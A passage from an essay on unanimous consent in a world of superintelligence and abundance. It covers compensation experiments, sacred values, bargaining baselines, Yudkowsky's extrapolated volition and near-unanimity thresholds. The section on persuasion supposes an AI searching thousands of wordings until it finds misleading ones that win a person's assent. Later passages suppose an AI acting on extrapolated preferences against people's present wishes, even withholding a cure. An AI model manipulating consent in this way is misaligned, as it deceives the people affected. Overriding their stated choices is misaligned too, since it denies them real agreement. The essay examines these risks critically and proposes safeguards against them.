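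One explanation is that people had seen accepting the site as a civic duty, and the money made it seem like a transaction. Economists call this crowding out. Payment gives people another reason to agree but weakens their sense of duty, so support falls if the second effect is larger. Another explanation is that people took the money as a warning, since residents who had thought the site was safe might wonder why anyone was offering them so much to live near it.

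A larger German experiment found a much smaller effect. Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines*, asked about 6,600 household heads to vote in an imaginary referendum on new power lines in their neighbourhood. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. Support was 66.8% in the group offered nothing, 62.6% in the group offered €100, €250 or €500 a year per household, and 65.5% in the group offered money for the community. The difference between the community offer and no offer could easily be chance. Support was only four percentage points lower with household payments than with no offer, compared with a drop of 26 points in the first Swiss survey, and the German drop was no longer statistically significant when Simora and colleagues left out city residents.

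They also asked opponents for their reasons. Only 10% said that the compensation was too low, while 37% took it as a sign that the lines would be harmful. More than half said they wouldn't give up an untouched landscape for money. They told respondents that German law requires communities to spend such compensation on nature conservation, but the offer still didn't raise support. So offering people more of the kind of thing they are losing doesn't always persuade them.

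These results are a poor guide to how people would respond to the much larger offers that abundance could fund. Simora and colleagues allow that money may crowd out goodwill only when the offer is below some threshold, and €500 a year may well be below it. Nobody has asked German householders whether they would accept a power line for €5 million. An offer that large would probably change many minds, though some people might take it as a sign that the line is extremely dangerous.

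Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990) surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and 1,201 people nationwide for *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*. Yearly payments did not significantly reduce Nevadans' opposition to a repository at Yucca Mountain. Their willingness to accept it depended more on how serious they thought the risk was to future generations, and on whether they trusted the Department of Energy to manage the site safely. Kunreuther and colleagues recommended strict federal standards and local control over how the site operated.

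### Offers of money for sacred land

Residents who fear radiation may have no protected value at stake, since they might change their minds if they believed the site was safe. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) studied people who did have protected values at stake. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The researchers classed participants as moral absolutists if they rejected any trade over an issue, such as giving up land, however great the benefit to their people. By this measure, 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees were moral absolutists.

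Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. The basic version required a painful concession, such as an Israeli withdrawal from 99% of the West Bank. The second added a material benefit, and the third added a symbolic concession by the other side.

| Who responded | What their side would give up | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
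| Settlers | 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | The right of return | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | The same Israeli concession |

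Participants who weren't absolutists opposed the deal less strongly when it came with a material benefit, as economists would expect. Absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. The sums were small, since $1 billion a year was only about $140 for each Israeli at the time. But absolutist settlers also reacted badly in an experiment that offered a much larger benefit, a life of peace and prosperity without the threat of war or terrorism.

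Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. They cut the odds that absolutist students would express intense anger and disgust by about half, and the odds that absolutist settlers would strongly support violence by three-quarters. The concessions didn't make participants more confident that the deal would bring peace or a Palestinian state, so people seem to have valued them for their own sake.

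Ginges and colleagues measured anger and support for violence, but not whether anyone would vote for the deal. A settler who no longer supported violence against a withdrawal might still veto it. The results show that money can make an absolutist harder to persuade and that recognition can make him less hostile, but not that recognition would win his consent.

In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Atran writes that material offers also backfired among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. The issues included Iran's right to nuclear capability, which had no religious meaning at first. In *What Sustains Wars* (2025), he maintained that trying to buy off devoted adversaries could backfire. But this evidence comes from Atran and his collaborators, and it would be more convincing if researchers with no stake in the theory replicated it.

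### How far protected values bend

Some psychologists doubt that people hold such values as firmly as they say. In laboratory experiments, mostly with North American students, people react with outrage to the idea of selling something sacred, but often give way when the trade is described differently or refusing would have serious enough consequences. Researchers have therefore called many such values "pseudosacred". Ginges and colleagues reply that these students were considering unrealistic scenarios, while their own participants were living through the dispute. But they accept that people will trade one sacred value for another, and therefore conclude that such values aren't infinitely important to the people who hold them.

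In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod argue that describing an issue differently can overcome some of the barriers to agreement. They draw on historical cases, the same three groups and interviews with leaders on both sides. What people stand to lose can matter too. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* found that non-religious Israelis could change their attitudes when they read about a concrete future threat to their country's democracy. They were weighing one cherished value against another, so they didn't have to put a price on either.

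The most useful evidence comes from a search over whole agreements. For *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (2025), Cavatorta, Groom and Sher surveyed 679 Israelis and 1,197 Palestinians in 2022. They divided the conflict into eight issues, including settlements, holy sites, prisoners and water. Each issue could stay as it was or change in a specified way, which made 2⁸ = 256 possible deals. Each person ranked eight deals and the status quo, and Cavatorta and colleagues used the rankings to estimate how much each public valued each change.

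By these estimates, both publics on average preferred 55 of the 256 deals to the status quo. All 55 included Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, the change Israelis valued most. The deal with the greatest joint gains combined recognition with freedom of movement, open access to holy sites and a release of prisoners, but did not change the settlements or borders. The best deals mixed a symbolic concession with practical improvements to daily life, which fits with what Ginges and colleagues found.

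A deal that two publics prefer on average is still very far from unanimous. A quarter of Israelis and about 5% of Palestinians ranked the status quo above all eight deals they saw, though some of them might have liked one of the other 248. The estimates also assume that people can trade any issue off against any other, which an absolutist refuses to do. Violence made agreement harder. Among Israelis who had been victims of the conflict or knew a victim, fewer than 30 deals were acceptable to both sides, compared with 99 among other Israelis. The survey took place before the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza, so the range of acceptable deals may have become much smaller since.

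Money doesn't always backfire in such conflicts. Cavatorta and colleagues cite research in which offers of direct benefits, including monetary compensation, increased support for a peace agreement among both Greek and Turkish Cypriots. Whether a payment insults someone probably depends on what it is for. A family may gladly accept money for a house they lost decades ago but refuse the same sum if they have to say the house was never theirs.

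### Searching for apologies, recognition and guarantees

Symbolic concessions take few resources, so a poor society can offer them as easily as a rich one. They require knowledge of what each side would find meaningful, which a superintelligence could search for. Eight issues with two options each allow 256 possible deals, while 30 such issues allow more than a billion, and an AI could also try different wordings, ceremonies and sequences of events. In interviews quoted by Ginges and colleagues, a Hamas spokesman wanted an Israeli apology for 1948 before talks about the right of return, and a former Israeli general wanted recognition of Israel as a Jewish state before dealing with Hamas. If each side is waiting for the other to go first, a mediator might get them to act at the same time.

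The main difficulty is that a symbolic concession to one side may violate a protected value of the other. In the deal that made the settlers less opposed, Palestinians gave up the right of return, which more than 80% of the refugees had refused to trade for any benefit. Under a unanimity rule, every refugee would have to agree to that concession too. Some apologies and acts of recognition don't require the giver to sacrifice anything sacred, and those are the ones worth searching for, but the concessions that mean most to one side may mean so much because they are painful for the other.

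An apology also loses its value if people think it isn't sincere. If an AI has drafted a thousand versions and picked the one most likely to win a vote, the recipients may see it as another bribe. The AI could help people understand what they have done to one another, but they would have to make the apology themselves and mean it.

Guarantees may be easier. Distrust was part of the problem for the Nevadans who worried about future generations and the Germans who took compensation as a warning. A superintelligence might design a much safer waste site, and residents could have the power to shut it down. This would work only if they trusted the AI's account of the risks more than they trusted the Department of Energy. A guarantee can't help someone who objects to the change itself, however safe it is.

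Separating payment from the sacred issue might also prevent some of the backlash. If everyone receives an equal share of AI-driven growth, the money doesn't look like payment for giving up a claim to Jerusalem. But people could then take the money and still use their vetoes. Making the payment depend on consent gives people a reason to agree, but also makes the payment look like a bribe.

### When persuasion stops counting as consent

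If nothing on offer satisfies an objector, an AI could try to change his mind. Telling him something true and relevant, such as how a policy threatens another value he cares about, seems compatible with real consent. But honest argument may not be enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that an argument able to convince someone after millions of years of reflection may not move him today. They compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. They also expect many people to want advisers who share their outlook, just as politicians choose aides who help pursue their goals without questioning those goals.

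Stronger methods can work where argument fails, but they may change a person's values without their agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy as a religious practice in the 19th century. After intense pressure from the US government, the Church's president announced in 1890 that he had received a revelation against it, and most Mormons today disapprove of polygamy. This is good evidence that people can come to reject even a sacred practice within a few generations. Today's Mormons would sincerely vote for the ban, but their support doesn't mean the Mormons of 1880 consented to it.

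A superintelligence might bring about such a change in an afternoon by finding the words that work on a particular person. Suppose only one wording in 10,000 would confuse a man into accepting a deal he would reject if he understood it. An AI that tried 100,000 wordings on a model of his mind would find about ten of these on average. It wouldn't need to intend to deceive him, because if it searched for any wording that made him say yes, it would find misleading ones along with honest ones.

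One possible safeguard is to show the person the same deal in several wordings, including one written by its opponents, and to count his consent only if he accepts all of them. This would exclude agreement that depends on a particular phrase. It would also exclude some legitimate reframing, since a person may reasonably care whether a payment compensates him for a wrong or buys his silence. The wordings would all have to describe the same terms, and the purpose of a payment can be one of those terms.

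He could also have a right to know how the AI intends to persuade him, and to stop listening without losing his veto. If a method works only while he is unaware of it, his agreement is weak evidence that he wants the change. A waiting period would help too, because someone who was confused or worn down may change his mind after a month. But if the AI had altered what he values, he would keep confirming his consent whenever asked, even though he would have objected before his values changed.

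## Whether a weaker standard of agreement would do

Suppose researchers develop a cheap cure for ageing and almost everyone wants it. A religious movement with four million members believes it is wrong for anyone to stop growing old. Its members can refuse the cure themselves, but they object to others taking it, and no payment would change their minds. Under strict unanimity, these four million people could keep the cure from the rest of the world's 8.3 billion.

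Many people who find unanimity attractive would conclude that it demands too much here and that a slightly weaker standard would do. They could compare the change with a different baseline, make the agreement earlier, disregard some kinds of objection, tolerate a few refusals, or ask what people would accept if they knew more. Each of these makes agreement much easier to reach, but only by not counting some refusals.

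### What happens if people refuse

Almost any change counts as an improvement when it is compared with a catastrophe. Suppose a woman values her present life at 100 and her death at 0, and a plan for governing AI would leave her at 95. Compared with the present, she loses 5 and can veto the plan. But if, without the plan, countries will race to build AI, and the race has a one-in-five chance of killing her, that future is worth only 80 to her. Compared with that future, the plan gains her 15.

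The argument for using the grimmer baseline is that keeping things as they are may no longer be possible. But people can make a baseline worse on purpose, as Alice did when she threatened to mistreat animals. Even without threats, what happens when talks fail depends on who has power. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes such bargains as "necessarily weighted by power", even if people feel that everyone deserves an equal say.

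Cederborg showed that a lottery can turn out very badly, even though it seems fairer because it gives everyone the same chance. He examined a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, that a superintelligence should act on people's extrapolated preferences rather than their present ones. In one version, an imaginary parliament settles disagreements. Each person has a delegate, and the delegates bargain as though a randomly chosen one of them will decide everything if they can't agree. The parliament would actually count votes, but the delegates imagine a lottery because otherwise a bare majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

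Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's objection in a 2023 note to Arbital's encyclopedia entry on the proposal, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. In his example, 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If the good future is worth 1 to each of the other 99%, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to each of them. They would do better to accept any deal worth more than −0.01, so agreement would be unanimous even on a deal that gave the 1% all the resources and left everyone else with nothing.

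A smaller group of fanatics would need a worse hell to take everything. For one person in a million, hell would have to be about a million times as bad as the good future is good. Cederborg thinks a superintelligence that wanted to hurt people could invent something that terrible. If suffering had a limit, and hell could only be as bad as the good future is good, the 1% could extract only 2% of the good future's value.

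The parliament's supporters wanted determined minorities to have influence. Arbital's example is vegans, who could protect animals because hardly anyone would care as much about harming them. But the same mechanism rewards anyone with strong feelings about other people. Cederborg imagines a man who would give up his wish to see others punished in return for extra resources, and who gets more the more hateful he is. A baseline of "no superintelligence" would remove this leverage, but it would give a veto back to people like Bob, who prefer that baseline to an AI that spares heretics.

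Everyday bargains need a baseline too. Krier points out that his AI agents could negotiate equally well from a right to make noise or a right to quiet, but that the choice determines who ends up richer. He calls it "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". The starting right can also determine whether there is any noise, because people often demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it.

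Suppose a musician would pay 5 for the right to practise at night but would want 10 to give it up, while his neighbour would pay 4 for quiet but would want 8 to give it up. They won't agree to a trade, whoever starts with the right. If the neighbour has it, the musician would pay less than the neighbour wants, so the nights stay quiet. If the musician has it, the neighbour would pay less than the musician wants, so the nights stay noisy.

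Krier would start from the rights courts have established over centuries and let democratic governments revise them. That seems sensible, but it means majorities would decide what each person's veto protects.

A baseline of existing rights also protects unjust holdings. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament set aside £20 million for the slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. The owners lost out relative to the status quo, but if the baseline is that nobody owns anybody, they owed the enslaved a great deal.

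Filoso describes how two of Wicksell's successors dealt with his demand for both consent and a just starting point. Richard Musgrave wanted governments to correct the distribution through compulsory taxes and seek consent only for spending on public services. Buchanan applied the consent requirement to the choice of constitutional rules and dropped the demand for a just starting point. Musgrave's approach seems easier to defend to people who start with little, but the rich would not have agreed to the taxes.

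### Striking the bargain early

Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a bargain struck now could give many people most of what they want at little cost, but that the same people would be much harder to satisfy once they were rich. They have in mind John Nash's bargaining solution, which picks the division that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what each would have without a deal.

Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 100 star systems. Ann has nothing yet. One system would give her every comfort she wants, worth 1,000 to her, and each further system would add only 1. Ben doesn't care about comforts and values every system at 1. Nash's solution gives Ann one system and Ben 99, because the product of their gains, 1,000 × 99, is larger than for any other division. Ann gets 91% of the value she would get from all 100 systems, and Ben gets 99% of the value he would.

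If they instead wait until Ann already has one system and all its comforts, each of the remaining 99 is worth 1 to both of them, so Nash's solution splits them equally. Ann ends up with about 50 systems instead of one, which raises her welfare by only about 5%. Ben gets half of what he would have had from the early bargain.

This is a good argument for bargaining early, since the first deal comes close to satisfying both of them. It also gives Ben a reason to hurry Ann into signing while she is poor. She may want to reopen the deal once she is rich, but Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible, and such a contract would stop her.

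Wicksell's scheme had a milder version of this feature. As Filoso observes, the vote was voluntary, but the state then collected the taxes by force. People can accept this when they are committing to only a year's taxes. A permanent division of the stars would also bind their descendants, who had no vote.

People can also agree on a procedure before anyone knows what it will produce. Arbital illustrates this with two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program his own figure into an AI, but both might accept an AI that worked out the answer from the evidence. According to the entry, this is easier before the AI has produced an answer, or if it doesn't reveal the answer. Once the scientists know the result, one of them has a reason to object to the method. Such an agreement therefore requires that people sign it while they are uncertain of the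 result and cannot withdraw once they learn it.

### Objections that might not count

Some of the most stubborn objections concern how other people live or fare. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1977 that a moral assessment of society should leave out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He thought we take other people's wishes into account out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't require us to help him hurt another.

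In the same year, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin described a broader category. He distinguished what people want for themselves from their external preferences, which he defined as preferences about the "assignment of goods and opportunities to others". These include kind wishes as well as cruel ones. According to *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (Ng, 1999), Harsanyi later proposed excluding external preferences too, even altruistic ones.

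The usual reason for excluding kind wishes is that they count some people more than once. In Ng's two-person example, one outcome gives welfare of 2 and 7, a total of 9, and another gives 6 and 2, a total of 8. If the second person cares half as much about the first person as about himself, adding that concern changes the totals to 10 and 11. The second outcome now has the higher total, but only because the first person's welfare counts one and a half times.

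This reason may have merit when adding up welfare, but it doesn't carry over to unanimity, where one objection blocks a change just as ten do. Anyone who wants to set aside an objection like Bob's needs Harsanyi's moral reason instead, and Bob will reply that he wants justice and bears no malice toward the heretics.

Ng thinks Dworkin's line excludes too much. A mother's wish for her child to live is a wish about someone else, but the child's death could make her suffer more than starvation would. Ng would count how other people's fates affect a person's own happiness, and leave out any concern beyond that. This seems right about the mother. But a fanatic may also suffer when he sees heretics enjoying themselves, and a rule that counted his distress would give him a reason to cultivate it. Ng accepts that society may have to ignore some real suffering because of such side effects.

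Cederborg proposes that an AI take a preference about a person into account only if the preference expresses concern for that person's wellbeing or if that person would approve of the AI doing so. In the parliament of delegates, this rule would remove the fanatics' leverage, because even a fanatic who won the imagined lottery couldn't have the AI torture anyone. Gregg and Jeff, who object to any improvement in a heretic's life, would also lose their vetoes.

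Cederborg presents this as a necessary safeguard, not a complete solution, and accepts that many cases would be hard to classify. An inquisitor who sincerely believes that punishment will save Steve's soul might describe his wish to punish Steve as concern for Steve's wellbeing. Bob could restate his objection without mentioning Dave by saying that he doesn't want to live under an unethical ruler, which sounds like a preference about his own life. Someone would have to decide whether to accept these descriptions, and would have great power over the result.

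Excluding preferences about other people also excludes objections that most of us would want to count. A vegan who opposes factory farming usually objects on behalf of the animals rather than himself. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people may be able to design digital minds that never complain about serving them, even if their servitude is wrong. If only those directly affected could object, nobody could object on behalf of these minds. Cederborg's rule does better because it still counts concern for a being's wellbeing, provided the rule protects animals and digital minds as well as people.

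A rule that excludes some people's votes could never pass unanimously, however carefully it is written, because excluded people like Bob would vote against it. Its defenders have to say that some refusals don't deserve respect. That may well be true, but it is a moral judgement about what people want, and part of unanimity's appeal was that it seemed to avoid such judgements.

### Almost everyone

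A rule can tolerate a few refusals without anyone having to judge the reasons for them. Wicksell eventually settled for this. According to *Wicksell, Knut*, an entry on Libertarianism.org, he set the threshold at three quarters or seven eighths and recognized that he was giving something up. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), he called it "a blatant injustice" to make people pay for something that does nothing for them or works against their interests. But Thomas reports that Wicksell also counted obstruction by a minority with a veto among the causes of political injustice. A lower threshold reduces such obstruction but lets the majority make more people pay for things that don't benefit them.

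Lowering the threshold helps considerably. The table uses two earlier examples. In one, losses follow an exponential distribution and everyone receives the same flat payment. In the other, a package combines many measures, and people's gains from them are independent and small on average.

| Share that must agree | Objectors allowed among 8.3 billion | Flat payment needed, as a multiple of the average loss | Measures needed in the package |
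|---|---|---|---|
| Seven eighths | 1 billion | 2 | 130 |
| 99.9% | 8.3 million | 7 | 960 |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 | 14 | 2,300 |
| Everyone | 0 | 23 | 4,000 |

Requiring agreement from 99.9% of people instead of everyone cuts the flat payment by more than two-thirds and the package by three-quarters. Scattered committed objectors also can't block agreement unless they make up more than one in a thousand people, and holdouts lose most of their power.

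A rule of 99.9% agreement would allow a decision to pass over the objections of 8.3 million people, nearly the population of Switzerland. This might be tolerable if they live all over the world and each lose a little. But the rule would also let everybody else vote to take everything owned by a country of that size, because it limits only how many people can object, regardless of how much they stand to lose.

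Wicksell's own scheme had a further gap, because members of parliament did the voting. He assumed that proportional representation would make parliament a miniature of the population. But in a parliament of 500, a group that made up one-thousandth of the population would probably have no seat, so even a unanimous parliament could overlook the group.

Drexler's standard, that almost everyone is better off and almost no one is worse off, is harder to compare because it measures people's welfare rather than their votes. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* gives no figure for either "almost", and working out who is better off is harder than counting votes. The two measures can also give different results, since someone who has become rich through growth may still vote against it on principle, and someone harmed by a change may be too frightened to object.

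A near-unanimity rule would be safer with some protection for people who are outvoted. They could have a right to full compensation, although money can't satisfy those who object on principle. A constitution could also forbid some things regardless of the vote, such as killing people or taking their homes. Both would prevent the worst abuses, but listing protected interests requires deciding which losses deserve a veto, a question that a simple count was supposed to avoid.

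### What people would accept on reflection

Some refusals rest on mistakes. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi imagines a man called Ron who has pneumonia and asks for an ineffective drug because he believes it is the best one. Harsanyi would say that Ron's informed preference is for the drug that works, since he would choose it if he knew the facts. If a superintelligence could correct every such mistake, many objections to worthwhile changes might disappear.

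Yudkowsky's proposal, as Arbital describes it, goes much further than correcting facts. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider every argument and understood themselves perfectly. It would act where most people's extrapolated preferences agreed and leave matters alone where they didn't. Nearly everyone would presumably still want to avoid extinction, for example, but they might never agree about pizza toppings, so the AI would let them choose their own.

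Under this standard, even an objector like Bob could count as agreeing, if his views would change once he understood more. But people could also count as agreeing to something they find horrifying. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of buying your partner a birthday present. You might suspect that after countless years of moral reflection you would see no reason to put your partner's interests above anyone else's, and would spend the money differently. Few people would cancel the present for that reason. Moorhouse and MacAskill think many people would regard their idealized self as "an undesirably alien creature", and such people have little reason to feel bound by what that self would accept.

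More reflection might not bring people together, either. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people who agree morally today to walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot in slightly different directions. The walkers are still close together, but if they keep going for 100 miles, they will end up far apart. The outcome also depends on the method of reflection. One person might trust his first intuitions while another gives them up for a simple theory, and an AI that chose one method for everyone could manufacture an agreement that another method would not have produced.

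Nobody can check the answer by asking people, because what they say now might differ from what they would say if they were better informed. Harsanyi acknowledges that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. Designers could reject a result that looked absurd and try again, but Arbital warns against doing this repeatedly. They would probably end up accepting the first result whose flaws they couldn't see.

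Harsanyi relied on people's own considered judgement when he discussed particular cases. He thought that whether an addict should give up a drug depended on what the addict decided after careful reflection. He mentions that Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than not think clearly. An AI that estimated what well-informed patients usually want might have concluded that Freud wanted the drugs. It would have needed to ask him and accept his refusal.

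### The cure for ageing

The religious movement's objection to the cure shows that the choice of baseline can decide the outcome before anyone votes, even under strict unanimity. If the baseline is a world in which everyone ages, any member of the movement can veto the cure. But if the baseline is a right to take whatever medicine one chooses, the movement would need unanimous agreement to ban the cure, and a single person who wants to go on living can veto the ban.

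Under the lottery baseline, how much the movement could demand depends on what it would do if it won. It makes up about one person in 2,000. If it would only ban the cure, everyone else would give up at most about a two-thousandth of the cure's value to avoid that risk. But if it would punish people who had taken the cure, and the punishment was 2,000 times as bad as the cure was good, its members could demand nearly all of the cure's value.

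An early bargain might have avoided the dispute. Twenty years before the discovery, the members might have gladly accepted a rule that adults choose their own medical treatment, because it would protect them from treatments they considered sinful. After the discovery, the same rule would let everyone else take the cure. Most members might feel bound by their agreement, but those who joined later never agreed to the rule, and members who had foreseen the cure would have refused it.

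Dworkin's exclusion would dismiss the movement's objection entirely, because the objection concerns what other people do. Under Cederborg's rule, a member could reply that she wants to protect her neighbours' souls, and someone would have to decide whether that was concern for their wellbeing. Ng's approach would count the member's grief if her daughter took the cure. None of the three would dismiss the objection of a young surgeon who feared that her seniors would never retire, because it concerns her own career.

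A threshold of 99.9% would approve the cure, because the movement has about 0.05% of the vote. With nine million members, the movement could block it. The threshold would also approve a version of the cure that spread through the air and killed four million people with a rare gene. Their objection would be far stronger than the movement's but would count the same. A sensible rule would give the people with the gene a veto however few they were, which requires judging the reasons for an objection.

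Extrapolated preferences could settle the dispute in either direction. The members, like Bob, might drop their belief once they knew more, or the rest of humanity might come to share it after a million years of thought. In the second case, a superintelligence that acted on the extrapolated view would withhold the cure from billions of people who wanted it and let them die, on the grounds that they would eventually have agreed.

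A right to choose one's own treatment, with a veto for anyone the cure would physically harm, is probably the best of these arrangements. It requires much less guesswork than extrapolation, and it protects people with a rare gene, who would be too few to matter in a simple count. Members of the movement could refuse the cure and live in communities without it, but they would still have to share the world with people who took it, under a rule they had voted against.
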